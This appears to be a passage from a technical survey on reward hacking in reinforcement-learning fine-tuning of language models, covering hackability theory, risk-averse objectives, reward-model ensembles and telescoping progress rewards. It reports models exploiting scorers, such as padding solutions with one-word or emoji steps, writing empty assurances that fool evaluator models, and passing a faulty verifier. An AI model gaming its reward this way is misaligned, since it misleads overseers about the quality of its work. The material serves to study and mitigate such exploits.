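Every return considered so far has some exploit, which raises the question of whether a better choice could have none. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, answer it for additive returns. They call two reward functions *hackable* on a set of policies if the set contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

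where $J_1$ and $J_2$ are the expected returns under the two rewards. If one reward is the proxy and the other the true reward, a policy can then improve on the proxy while getting worse in truth.

Their example is a robot that should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot must either clean a room for certain or leave it, but hackable if the robot can clean a room with some probability in between. Cleaning only the attic has a proxy return of 1 and a true return of 1, while cleaning the kitchen for certain and the attic with probability 0.9 has a lower proxy return of 0.9 but a higher true return of 1.9.

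The theorem generalizes this to any set of policies that contains some policy and every policy with sufficiently similar action probabilities. Two reward functions are unhackable on such a set only if they rank all its policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. The result applies to the set of all policies that depend only on the current state, and even to the subset of nearly optimal ones.

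Finite sets of policies are an exception because they always allow some unhackable pair whose members rank the policies differently. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a minor condition missing from the original statement of this exception.

The proof relies on the sum. Let $F_\pi(s,a)$ be the expected number of times, with discounting, that policy $\pi$ takes action $a$ in state $s$. The expected return is then

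$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\,F_\pi(s,a)$$

which is linear in these visit counts. The proof in the appendix of *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* uses this linearity twice. Policies with equal returns form a flat surface in the space of visit counts. If the surfaces for the two rewards cross at some policy, there is a nearby policy that is better under one reward and worse under the other, so for an unhackable pair the surfaces must coincide. Linearity then extends this agreement from a small neighborhood to the whole set.

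Neither use works for a minimum. Suppose an episode has two steps, each with a good action worth 1 and a bad action worth 0, and the policy picks the good action with probability $p$ in the first step and $q$ in the second. The expected sum is $p + q$, which is linear in the visit counts, but the expected minimum is $pq$, which isn't. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives a more general proof based on gradients, but part of that proof still assumes linearity in the visit counts.

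This gap in the proof doesn't make the minimum safe, because Skalse and colleagues also give a simpler argument that covers it when policies can use memory. If two objectives are unhackable and neither is constant, they share a best policy and a worst policy. Let $\pi_\lambda$ choose once, at the start of the episode, to follow the best policy with probability $\lambda$ and the worst one otherwise. Any policy $\pi$ then has the same value as some mixture $\pi_\alpha$ under the first objective and some mixture $\pi_\beta$ under the second. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differed, a mixture halfway between them would be better than $\pi$ under one objective and worse under the other. Unhackability rules this out, so $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are equal for every policy, and the two objectives rank all policies identically.

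The argument requires only that the return of a mixture of policies equal the mixture of their returns. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* notes that, in its own version of the argument, this property follows from the linearity of expectation. The property therefore holds for the expected minimum, maximum or median of an episode's step rewards, but not for a CVaR or quantile over episodes. This version of the argument is also the relevant one for a language model, which can see everything it has written so far. So a minimum of PRM scores is hackable with respect to any true expected return, unless the two rank all policies identically or one of them is constant.

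Suppose the cleaning robot's owner cares about the dirtiest of the three rooms, but the proxy is the minimum over only the attic and bedroom.

| Policy | Attic | Bedroom | Kitchen | Proxy minimum | True minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean two rooms thoroughly | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Clean all three fairly well | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The proxy and the true objective are both minimums, but they rank the two policies in opposite orders because the proxy leaves out a room.

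The theorem proves that a harmful pair of policies exists, but not that training will move from the better one to the worse one, or that the loss will be large. Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict, and *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls it clearly too restrictive. A milder definition could ignore small disagreements. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* does this for errors in a model of the environment, by counting a reversal only if both differences exceed a tolerance $\varepsilon$. The robot's reversal, with differences of 0.2 and 0.6, would still count at any tolerance below 0.2.

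Skalse and colleagues conclude that developers must restrict the possible policies, limit the optimization or use methods that don't optimize a reward. A required answer format restricts the policies, and ending a run before the exploit appears limits the optimization. Both work with any return, but a developer who ends a run early needs a check other than the PRM, because the PRM's reward keeps rising after the exploit begins.

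## Risk-averse fine-tuning over responses and over reward models

Several groups have fine-tuned language models to maximize CVaR or a similar risk measure instead of the average reward. These methods make low-scoring responses rarer, but they can also encourage exploits, which score high and often do so very reliably. Another risk-averse method scores each response with several reward models and uses the lowest score. This can remove the incentive to use an exploit, as long as at least one of the models gives the exploit a low score.

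### Training on the worst responses

Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, start from a CVaR update that earlier researchers developed for other reinforcement learning tasks:

1. Sample a batch of responses and score each one.
2. Find the empirical quantile $\hat q$. With ten responses and a risk level $\alpha$ of 0.3, this is the third-lowest score.
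3. Give each response with a score $R$ at or below $\hat q$ an advantage of $(R - \hat q)/\alpha$, and give every other response 0.
4. Apply the usual policy gradient.

If the three lowest scores are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, the differences from the quantile are −0.4, −0.2 and 0. Training shifts probability from the two worst responses to the others. The update would be the same whether the best response scored 0.6 or 6. A rare exploit with a very high score therefore gains probability more slowly than it would if training maximized the mean, but the update does not discourage it.

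A model trained only on its lowest-scoring responses may never learn what a good response looks like. Chaudhary and colleagues therefore start by training on the whole batch and gradually drop the highest-scoring responses until only the worst fraction remains. They also simplify step 3 by running PPO, a standard policy-gradient algorithm, on the remaining responses. Each response in the batch answers its own randomly drawn prompt, so the worst responses come largely from the hardest prompts.

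The models had to continue a movie review in a positive tone or a possibly toxic text without toxicity, and classifiers scored the continuations. The table shows average scores on the hardest prompts for GPT-2, a small early language model, with standard deviations over three seeds. Higher scores are better.

| Task | Ordinary fine-tuning | Risk-averse fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews | −1.16 ± 0.37 | −0.44 ± 0.51 |
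| Online comments | 1.69 ± 0.03 | 2.06 ± 0.06 |
| Toxicity prompts | 2.56 ± 0.08 | 2.83 ± 0.05 |

The toxicity gains are clear, while the gain on reviews is large but uncertain. Risk aversion also did better on reviews in a single run with the larger GPT-J, with −1.11 against −1.51.

Chaudhary and colleagues measured sentiment, toxicity, fluency and diversity, but not reward exploitation. They note only that their model didn't shorten its responses or resort to repeating a positive word such as "great". One of their examples, however, looks like a mild exploit of the sentiment classifier. The prompt is a review that calls a movie awful and its plot stupid, and breaks off at "The acting". The risk-averse model continued "was fantastic and I loved", which raised the score from −2.99 to 0.69, although the task was to complete the review coherently. The ordinary fine-tuned model also turned to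 praise, but raised the score less.

### One model for several risk levels

A designer may want to penalize bad responses to every prompt rather than concentrate on hard prompts. Suppose three responses to an easy prompt score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and three responses to a hard one score 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The worst third of the whole batch consists of the responses scoring 0.2 and 0.1, both to the hard prompt. Taking the worst third for each prompt instead selects one response to each, scoring 0.7 and 0.1.

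*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) computes the CVaR separately for each prompt. The model receives the risk level as an input, so a user can choose how cautious it should be without retraining it. The method uses the CVaR formula with an adjustable target, which a small network predicts from the prompt and the risk level, instead of sorting scores. Training raises the target when less than a fraction $\alpha$ of the responses fall below it and lowers it when more do, so the target settles near the $\alpha$-quantile.

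Liu and colleagues trained Pythia-70M, a very small model, at risk levels from 0.1 to 0.9 and tested it at levels in between. On a task that penalizes harmful responses, the worst fifth of its responses scored 8.54 on average. A model trained with Chaudhary and colleagues' method for exactly that level scored 8.58, and one trained at level 0.9, which is close to the ordinary mean, scored only 5.57. Caution didn't lower scores on this task, since the model trained at level 0.1 also did better than the one trained at 0.9 when the test covered the worst 80% of responses.

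The measures are again harmfulness, sentiment and toxicity, but Liu and colleagues also had a separate language model, Gemma 4 31B, judge the responses. This is at least a partial check for exploitation, because a response that exploits the training reward might not do well with another judge. On the harmfulness task, the judge almost never preferred the untrained model. Models trained for a single risk level won 52.5% to 56.4% of their comparisons with the adjustable model. The judge compared only finished models, so these results can't show whether the reward and true quality diverged during training. Liu and colleagues list reward hacking as a possible limitation and recommend human evaluation.

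### RiskPO and bundles of questions

*RiskPO* (Ren, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses risk aversion to improve mathematical reasoning. Its verifiable reward is always 0 or 1, so quantiles of the reward provide little information. The method therefore groups questions into bundles, usually of five, and scores each bundle by the number of correct answers.

Their objective gives extra weight to the lowest 20% of bundle scores, ordinary weight to the next 60% and none to the top 20%. Suppose the quantiles that separate these groups are 1 and 4 correct answers, and the lowest group counts double. The formula in the paper then gives these advantages:

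| Correct answers in the bundle | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage | −5 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

Getting a fifth answer right earns nothing extra, so training concentrates on bundles with several failures. Bundling also helps with questions the model always gets wrong. GRPO gives all answers to such a question an advantage of 0, but with bundling they still share their bundle's advantage.

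On six mathematics benchmarks, a model with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 46.65% with RiskPO, 43.87% with the next-best method and 40.41% with GRPO. About 70% of the lead over GRPO comes from two AIME competition sets, which, judging by the scores, have 30 problems each. Without them, RiskPO averages 53.3% and GRPO 50.6%. RiskPO also kept the model's outputs more varied during training, and its lead grew when the model had 8 or 16 attempts at a problem.

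Ren and colleagues therefore measured accuracy and exploration rather than reward exploitation. A rule-based answer verifier is harder to fool than a sentiment classifier, but policies can still exploit a faulty one. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), GRPO training raised a faulty verifier's acceptance rate from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share of correct responses fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. All five seeds showed the same pattern.

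RiskPO's objective would not reverse this preference. If an exploit passes the checker more often than honest work on every question, it makes high bundle scores more likely and low ones less likely. Every quantile and every CVaR of the bundle score is then at least as high with the exploit as with honest work.

### When risk aversion favors an exploit

Risk-averse fine-tuning can favor an exploit that maximizing the mean reward would not. Suppose honest answers score 0.6, 0.8 or 1.0 with equal probability, while an exploit always scores 0.78. Honest answers have the higher mean, at 0.8, but the exploit has the higher minimum, so a policy trained to maximize the minimum would choose the exploit.

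| Objective | Honest answers | Exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| CVaR of the worst third | 0.60 | 0.78 |

Honesty has a slightly higher mean than the exploit but a much lower CVaR over the worst third. The exploit has the higher CVaR at every level below about 0.91.

Training would also have a clear path to the exploit. If the policy uses it with probability $p$ and otherwise answers honestly, the two objectives are

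$$\text{mean} = 0.8 - 0.02p, \qquad \text{CVaR}_{1/3} = 0.6 + 0.18p$$

Each additional use of the exploit raises the CVaR, so training on the CVaR pushes $p$ toward 1, whereas training on the mean pushes it toward 0.

Real exploits often have this kind of steady score. An honest solution's score depends on the problem's difficulty and on whether the model makes a mistake, but a stock reply gets about the same score every time. In the EPFL rerun of PURE, for example, the supervised PRM gave blank or very short replies about 0.65. A policy whose honest solutions sometimes score far below that could raise its lowest scores by not attempting the problem.

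Risk aversion does help against an exploit that sometimes fails. Suppose honest answers always score 0.8, and an exploit scores 1 nine times out of ten but 0 when a filter catches it. The exploit has the higher mean, 0.9, but the worst third of its scores averages only 0.7, so CVaR at that level favors honest answers. A developer could therefore combine CVaR with an imperfect detector of exploits. Without a detector or some other source of low scores, CVaR gives no way to tell which high scores are wrong.

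### The lowest of several reward models

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) treats reward hacking as decision-making with a misspecified reward model, and describes methods that penalize responses whose estimated reward is less trustworthy. Disagreement between reward models is one sign of an untrustworthy estimate. Suppose three models score an exploit and an honest answer as follows.

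| Response | Scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit | 0.95, 0.95, 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.64 |
| Honest answer | 0.70, 0.70, 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.68 |

The exploit has the higher mean because its two high scores outweigh the low one, but the honest answer ranks higher under the minimum, or under a variance penalty with a weight above about 0.13. CVaR over responses wouldn't help if each response's reward were the mean of its three scores. If exploits always average 0.70 and honest answers 0.68, their CVaRs are also 0.70 and 0.68, so exploits still rank higher.

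Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, gave early evidence for this approach. They call maximizing the minimum reward across the ensemble *worst-case optimization* and point out that it works if at least one reward model doesn't overestimate the true reward. To measure exploitation directly, they used a reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human judgment. This model labeled the data for five much smaller reward models, which differed only in their random seeds. In one version of the experiment, they made a quarter of the labels wrong.

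In best-of-N selection with up to 12,500 responses, neither the minimum nor the variance penalty led to exploitation, but the mean did when the labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the minimum reduced exploitation but eliminated it only with a small added penalty for drifting from the original model. Eliminating it with a single reward model took a drift penalty 20 times as large, which hurt performance.

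Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, were less optimistic. They trained reward models on human preferences or annotations instead of labels from another model, and found that ensembles were more robust when their members had been pretrained separately than when they shared a pretraining run. Summaries chosen by best-of-N selection with separately pretrained ensembles beat the original model's outputs 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for ensembles with shared pretraining and 85.3% for single reward models. Both ensemble figures come from averaging the members' rewards. Taking the minimum was worse overall, although rules more cautious than the mean did slightly better with smaller reward models on the summarization task.

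Eisenstein and colleagues also noted that preference training only constrains the difference between a reward model's scores for two responses to the same prompt, so all its scores for that prompt can shift by any constant. If one model's scores are 5 points lower than the others' on some prompt, the minimum always comes from that model and the rest of the ensemble has no effect. They prevented this by adding a training term that pulls the two scores in each pair toward a sum of zero.

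The minimum can also reject good responses. If an unusual but excellent answer scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.4 from three reward models and a bland one scores 0.6 from each, the minimum ranks the bland answer higher. Coste and colleagues acknowledge that such caution can reduce performance. Even so, *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes the minimum and the variance penalty as the more effective ways to combine reward models. Ensembles also often require more computation to train or run, according to *UMM-RM* (2025), which surveys lighter versions whose reward models share most of their parameters. Sharing parameters may reduce the diversity that made Eisenstein and colleagues' better ensembles work.

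### Errors that the reward models share

A minimum offers no protection when every reward model overrates the same response. Eisenstein and colleagues found five such exploits when they trained with the mean reward of an ensemble. Lists appeared in about 8% of the responses in the preference data for a helpful assistant, but in about half of the assistant's responses after training. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries instead became shorter and left out numbers. Every model in the ensemble rewarded these changes, so the minimum would probably have rewarded them too.

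The reason is easy to write down. Let each reward model's score be the true reward $r$ plus a shared error $\delta$ and an individual error $\varepsilon_i$. Then

$$\min_i (r + \delta + \varepsilon_i) = r + \delta + \min_i \varepsilon_i$$

The minimum reduces the effect of individual overestimates but leaves the shared error as it was.

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) prove a related result for the mean in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*. As the number of independently trained reward models grows, the policy approaches the one that their average bias would produce. The paper doesn't test ensembles experimentally. The harm from that bias depends strongly on the drift penalty. With a penalty of weight $\lambda$, the best policy multiplies the original probability of each response by a factor proportional to $e^{r/\lambda}$, where $r$ is the response's reward. Overrating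 an exploit by 0.5 therefore multiplies its odds against a correctly scored response by 2.7 if $\lambda$ is 0.5, but by 148 if $\lambda$ is 0.1. This helps explain why Coste and colleagues still needed a drift penalty.

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that a developer cannot find an error shared by all the judges by comparing their scores. If three judges each give a response 0.9, it may deserve 0.9, or it may deserve 0.3 and every judge may have overrated it by 0.6. Telling these cases apart requires outside evidence, such as a known answer. In one of the paper's tests, four judges were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones. If all pairs of judges are equally correlated, that figure implies a correlation of about 0.56, and even an unlimited number of such judges would be equivalent to fewer than two independent ones.

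Afrin and Shihab also compared ways of combining five judges' scores to choose the best of 32 answers to grade-school math problems. Using the minimum score gave a correct answer for 13 of 120 problems and using the mean gave one for 12, so neither was clearly better. The model that wrote the answers got only 3% of them right, which makes this a poor test of either rule. Like Eisenstein and colleagues, though, they found that an ensemble beat a single judge.

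In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a model on math problems by asking other language models whether each answer was correct and using the log probability of "Yes" as the reward. With one evaluator, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90% but collapsed in longer runs, as the model learned to write empty assurances that its answer had to be right. They then averaged the rewards from four evaluators of different model families. Training became smoother but still collapsed, because the model found phrases that most of the evaluators endorsed.

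Averaging the logarithms of the evaluators' probabilities comes closer to taking the minimum than ordinary averaging does. If three evaluators give "Yes" a probability of 0.95 and the fourth gives it 0.01, the ordinary average is 0.72, while the average of the logarithms corresponds to a probability of only 0.30. A single very low score would therefore have reduced the reward considerably. A true minimum would have given that score even more influence, but none of these 2026 studies trained a policy on one.

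Known answers worked better than additional evaluators. When Rentschler and Roberts gave the evaluator the correct answer for 10% of the problems, accuracy remained stable, and with 1% it declined only slightly. But in the EPFL study, verifiable rewards on 10% of the problems didn't stop the exploits. Using the logarithm of the probability of "Yes" as the reward may explain some of the difference. If an evaluator with the correct answer lowers the probability for a wrong response from 0.9 to 0.001, the reward falls by 6.8. An exploit that raises the probability from 0.9 to 0.99 when the evaluator doesn't have the answer adds only about 0.1. A few problems with known answers can therefore outweigh many successful exploits.

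## Keeping the sum and changing the step rewards

A designer can also keep the sum and change the step rewards. The best-known way is to reward each step for the change it makes to a measure of progress. If the agent undoes some work and then redoes it, the loss and the gain cancel, so the loop adds nothing to the sum.

### Paying for the change in progress

Let $\Phi_t$ be a progress score after step $t$, such as the share of a task's subgoals that the agent has completed. If step $t$ earns $r_t = \Phi_t - \Phi_{t-1}$, every score between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum telescopes:

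$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t = \Phi_T - \Phi_0$$

Suppose an agent starts with a score of 0. Its first step raises the score to 0.2 and its second raises it to 0.6. It then undoes the second step and repeats it, so its scores are 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.6. The changes in score are 0.2, 0.4, −0.4 and 0.4, which add up to 0.6. The table compares this episode with three others.

| Progress after each step | Sum of scores | Sum of changes | Minimum score | Maximum score |
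|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.2, 0.6, 0.2, 0.6 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.2, 0.6, 1.0 (finished) | 1.8 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 |

If each step's reward is the score itself, the agent gains by looping. One more loop would raise the sum to 2.4, more than the agent gets for finishing. Looping doesn't increase the other three returns, but only the sum of changes ranks all four episodes sensibly. The minimum is 0.2 in every row because progress starts low, and the maximum doesn't fall when the agent permanently loses progress. A minimum works better with scores that rate each step separately, like those from many process reward models (PRMs), than with scores that track progress.

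The designer has to penalize losses as well as reward gains. If the agent received only the positive changes, the loop would earn 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.4 = 1.0, as much as finishing.

### Why the reward has to be a difference

Chen, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *ViStep-RL*, prove that no other kind of progress reward has this property. They consider any reward $F(\varphi, \psi)$ that depends only on the progress before a step, $\varphi$, and after it, $\psi$. They call it *loop-neutral* if it adds up to 0 over every sequence of scores that ends where it began. Their theorem is that the loop-neutral rewards are exactly those of the form

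$$F(\varphi, \psi) = h(\psi) - h(\varphi)$$

where $h$ can be any function of progress. Telescoping proves one direction. For the other, define $h(x) = F(0, x)$. The loop from 0 to $x$ and back must add up to 0, so $F(x, 0) = -h(x)$. The loop from 0 to $\varphi$ to $\psi$ and back to 0 then gives $h(\varphi) + F(\varphi, \psi) - h(\psi) = 0$, which is the formula above.

Loop neutrality is stricter than a designer needs, because an agent also gains nothing by repeating a loop that loses reward. Chen and colleagues' own reward is the change in progress minus a penalty for each error, so a loop that contains an error loses reward.

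### Potential-based reward shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell introduced a more general construction in 1999, *potential-based reward shaping*. It adds the change in a potential $\Phi$ to an existing reward $R$:

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a) + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

As *Linking Process to Outcome* explains, any policy that is optimal under the new reward is also optimal under the old one. The reason is visible in the Bellman equation. If $V$ is the best achievable value under $R$, then $V' = V - \Phi$ satisfies

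$$V'(s) = \max_a \mathbb{E}\left[R(s,a) + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + \gamma V'(s')\right]$$

because the two terms in $\Phi(s')$ cancel. This is the ordinary Bellman equation for $R'$. Each action available in a state loses the same amount, $\Phi(s)$, so the best one remains the best.

The argument holds when outcomes are random, and the agent doesn't need to remember its past rewards as long as the potential depends only on the current state. A minimum has neither advantage. After one terrible step, the running minimum also usually gives a reward of 0 for the rest of the episode, while a progress reward still gives credit for each step of the recovery.

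The guarantee requires the potential to be the same, usually 0, wherever an episode can end. Otherwise the final potential becomes part of the goal. Designers who reward only progress want this, since the final score is their goal. For them, the theorem means only that spreading the final score across the steps leads to the same best policy as giving it all at the end. It doesn't show whether the final score measures success.

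If the designer rewards plain differences, discounting stops gains and later losses from cancelling. With $\gamma = 0.9$, an agent that moves from 0.2 to 0.6 and straight back earns 0.4 − 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.04. If it loses the gain ten steps later instead, it earns 0.26. The factor $\gamma$ in the shaping formula prevents this. The rewards for the two moves are then 0.34 and −0.42, and their discounted total is −0.038, the same as for waiting at 0.2 for two steps.

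### What the final score can hide

A sum of changes in progress depends only on where the episode starts and ends. If progress is measured by distance to the door, the delivery robot gets the same return for crossing the flower bed as for going around it. Later steps can therefore still make up for a bad one. This is reasonable when a model corrects its own arithmetic, but not when a step does damage that the progress score doesn't measure.

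Telescoping limits the effect of random scoring errors. Chen and colleagues show that if the measured progress after step $t$ is off by $\eta_t$, the return is off by $\eta_T - \eta_0$. With errors of up to 0.1, the return of a 30-step episode is off by at most 0.2, while the sum of the raw scores could be off by 3. Errors at intermediate steps still distort the credit for the steps around them.

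However, the errors don't stay random, because training favors endings that the score overrates. Under a telescoping reward, one such ending is enough for a high return. A response with PRM scores of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.95 has a final score of 0.95 but a minimum of 0.3, so the policy would also have to raise the first two scores to exploit the minimum.

### Experiments that pay for progress

Chen and colleagues trained agents to answer questions about a series of images. Earlier images disappear from the prompt, so the agents have to save notes. Each task is a graph of subgoals, and a subgoal counts as complete only if its evidence and all its prerequisites pass a rule-based check. The table shows how often a 3-billion-parameter model gave the right answer with valid evidence for every subgoal.

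| Reward for progress | 500 test episodes | 200 held-out episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Change in progress | 25.8% | 15.5% |
| None | 23.8% | 12.5% |
| Progress score at every step | 22.6% | 12.0% |

Rewarding the score at every step did slightly worse than giving no reward for progress. On the larger set, rewarding the change in score beat rewarding the score itself by 3.2 points, with a 95% interval of 1.0 to 5.6. Its lead over giving no progress reward is less certain, because it amounts to 10 episodes out of 500.

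The likely reason is that rewarding the score at every step can give an agent a higher return for stalling than for finishing. In a task with five equal subgoals and ten steps, an agent that completes four subgoals in the first step and never answers collects 10 × 0.8 = 8, while one that progresses evenly to completion collects 0.1 + 0.2 + … + 1.0 = 5.5. Rewarding the change in score instead gives them returns of 0.8 and 1. The completion rates fit this explanation but don't show whether the agents stalled.

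A learned progress score is easier to fool than a rule-based check. To build such a score, Zhou, Cao and Ye (2026), in *From Correctness to Utility*, gave the beginnings of solutions to six small language models and measured how much each beginning raised the models' chance of solving the problem. They then trained a *prefix utility model* to predict which of two beginnings helps more. In reinforcement learning, they split each response into at most eight segments and credited each segment with the change in predicted utility.

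They compared this model with an ordinary PRM and with PQM, which estimates the value of a partial solution. The table shows the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics benchmarks after training.

| Process reward | Process reward only | With verifiable rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Change in prefix utility | 57.2% | 58.1% |
| Change in PQM value | 48.8% | 49.2% |
| PRM score minus 0.5 | 47.9% | 53.6% |
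| None | – | 55.2% |

With only a process reward, the PRM and PQM runs improved at first and then collapsed, as the policy learned to write longer responses that scored well. The prefix-utility run stayed stable and outperformed training on verifiable rewards alone.

The PQM run matters most here because it also rewarded changes in score and still failed. Telescoping removes the gain from loops, but added length still increases the return if the score rises with length. Zhou and colleagues trained their utility model partly on pairs of prefixes with nearly equal lengths, which may have made it harder to exploit through length.

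Their results also show that crediting every step helps. On 5,700 problems that the policy had failed in all 16 attempts, GRPO (the group-based training method) had almost nothing to learn from, because the answers to a problem were usually all wrong. After 20 training steps, the policy trained on prefix utility alone was about 21 points ahead.

Yue, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Promoting Efficient Reasoning with Verifiable Stepwise Reward*, don't use a learned score. They cut the policy's reasoning off at several points, have it answer a few times from each point, and reward the change in accuracy. They aimed to shorten overlong reasoning rather than to prevent reward exploitation. On the 2024 AIME competition, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's responses fell from 12,605 tokens each to 7,065, while its accuracy rose from 28.8% to 29.2%.

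Most steps didn't change the accuracy, so plain differences gave the policy little to learn from. Yue and colleagues therefore gave such steps a discounted copy of the next sizable change, if one followed soon enough. Without this look-ahead, responses shrank only to 8,638 tokens. But with it, the rewards no longer telescope to the total change in accuracy. Suppose accuracy starts at 0.2, stays there for two steps and rises to 0.6 on the third. With a discount of 0.9, the three steps earn 0.324, 0.36 and 0.4, a total of 1.08 instead of 0.4. Stalling before a breakthrough would therefore increase the total reward, although responses got shorter in these runs.

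### Clipping the step rewards

*On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* gives an extreme example of a model inflating a sum of PRM scores. Asked for the tenth term of a number sequence, the model began with steps like "Understand pattern", which scored 0.98, and then wrote steps consisting of one word or an emoji. Some of these scored only 0.12, but any positive score adds to the sum, and the return reached 146.42.

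One of the paper's remedies, *Clip*, replaces each score with

$$\min(\text{score} - \eta,\ 0)$$

where $\eta$ is a threshold. With $\eta = 0.7$, scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 become 0, −0.2 and 0. Padding can't raise this sum, and good steps can't make up for bad ones. Pan and colleagues describe Clip as a cap on the process reward, but a cap alone wouldn't work, because twenty steps capped at 0.7 still add up to 14. The subtraction is what removes the profit.

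Like a minimum, Clip counts only bad steps, but it penalizes all of them instead of just the worst. The ordinary Bellman equation still applies. Clip also shares the minimum's main weakness, which is that a policy can reach the highest possible sum, 0, by writing one safe step and stopping. The paper always combined Clip with a verifiable reward.

The other remedy, *Delta*, sets each step's reward to its score minus the next step's score, which is the reverse of rewarding progress. The last step gets 0, and the one before it gets its full score. If the first three of four steps score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the rewards are 0.1, 0.1, 0.7 and 0. They add up to 0.9 from the first step on, 0.8 from the second and 0.7 from the third. Since training credits each step with the rewards from that step onward, each step except the last is credited with its own PRM score, regardless of later scores.

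The researchers tested these rewards on the MATH problems with Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, which solved 24.9% of them before training.

| Reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Verifiable reward only | 30.6% |
| With PRM scores | 11.2% (after the first of five epochs) |
| With Clip | 30.3% |
| With Delta | 30.7% |
| With Clip and Delta | 31.4% |

Both remedies prevented the collapse, but even together they improved on the verifiable reward alone by less than a point. A fixed penalty per step was less reliable. In tests on artificially padded solutions, it could still rank repetition above the correct solution.

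### Shorter horizons and smaller weights

Delta in effect shortens the process reward's horizon to a single step. In principle, this prevents exploits that need an unrewarded setup. For example, an agent rewarded only for positive changes in progress can gain extra reward by undoing a step and redoing it. The reward comes only when it redoes the step, so an agent that looks one step ahead has no reason to undo anything. It also has no reason to do useful preparation that brings no immediate reward.

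A short horizon doesn't help when each unnecessary step scores well by itself. Zhou and colleagues' PRM run credited each segment only with its own score, and the responses still grew longer. The same happened in the video-editing experiment in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, where each turn's process reward affected only that turn. No experiment seems to have varied only the horizon.

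The video-editing researchers instead phased out the process reward partway through training.

| | Outcome reward only | Fixed process weight | Decayed process weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 0.413 | 0.334 | 0.447 |
| Score on fine cuts | 0.201 | 0.239 | 0.293 |
| Turns per episode | 45 | 82 | 57 |
| Episodes stopped by a budget limit | 0.3% | 44.1% | 6.2% |

Most of the gain over outcome rewards comes from fine cuts, the longest tasks, in which the agent adds sound and transitions. The untrained agent took an average of 87 turns on these tasks, and a judge rated 36% of its turns bad and 17% good. An outcome reward gives every turn the same credit. A minimum would base the return on just one of the about 31 bad turns, which doesn't seem much better.

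Decaying the step reward's weight requires an outcome reward that can guide training on its own and a good guess about when the exploit will begin. The researchers chose their schedule after a run with a fixed weight went wrong.

### The closest comparison with a minimum return

*Linking Process to Outcome* compares a telescoping reward with PURE, the training method based on the minimum. Its reward model estimates $h(t)$, the probability that step $t$ ruins the solution if all earlier steps were fine. The probability that the solution is still on track after step $t$ is then

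$$S(t) = (1 - h(1))(1 - h(2))\cdots(1 - h(t))$$

and the step reward is $\log(1 - h(t))$, the change in $\log S$. If $h$ is 0.1, 0.1 and 0.5, the rewards are −0.105, −0.105 and −0.693. They add up to −0.904, the logarithm of $S(3) = 0.405$.

This sum ranks responses in the same order as the product of the values $1 - h(t)$, so the method is also a non-additive return written as a sum. No step reward is positive, so padding a response with extra steps can't raise its return. Stopping early could raise it, unless the reward model scores a missing answer as an error.

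The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B after training with each method.

| Benchmark | PURE | Telescoping reward | PURE with verifiable rewards | Telescoping reward with verifiable rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 76.0 | 77.8 | 82.4 | 80.4 |
| Minerva Math | 30.8 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 43.0 |
| OlympiadBench | 36.7 | 39.3 | 41.3 | 42.1 |
| Average | 47.8 | 52.4 | 54.6 | 55.2 |

Training with verifiable rewards alone averaged 50.9. The telescoping reward leads PURE by 4.5 points without verifiable rewards but by only 0.6 with them. The paper also tested three small competition sets, where the largest gap, 43.3% against 26.6% on the 2024 AIME, is a difference of five problems out of 30.

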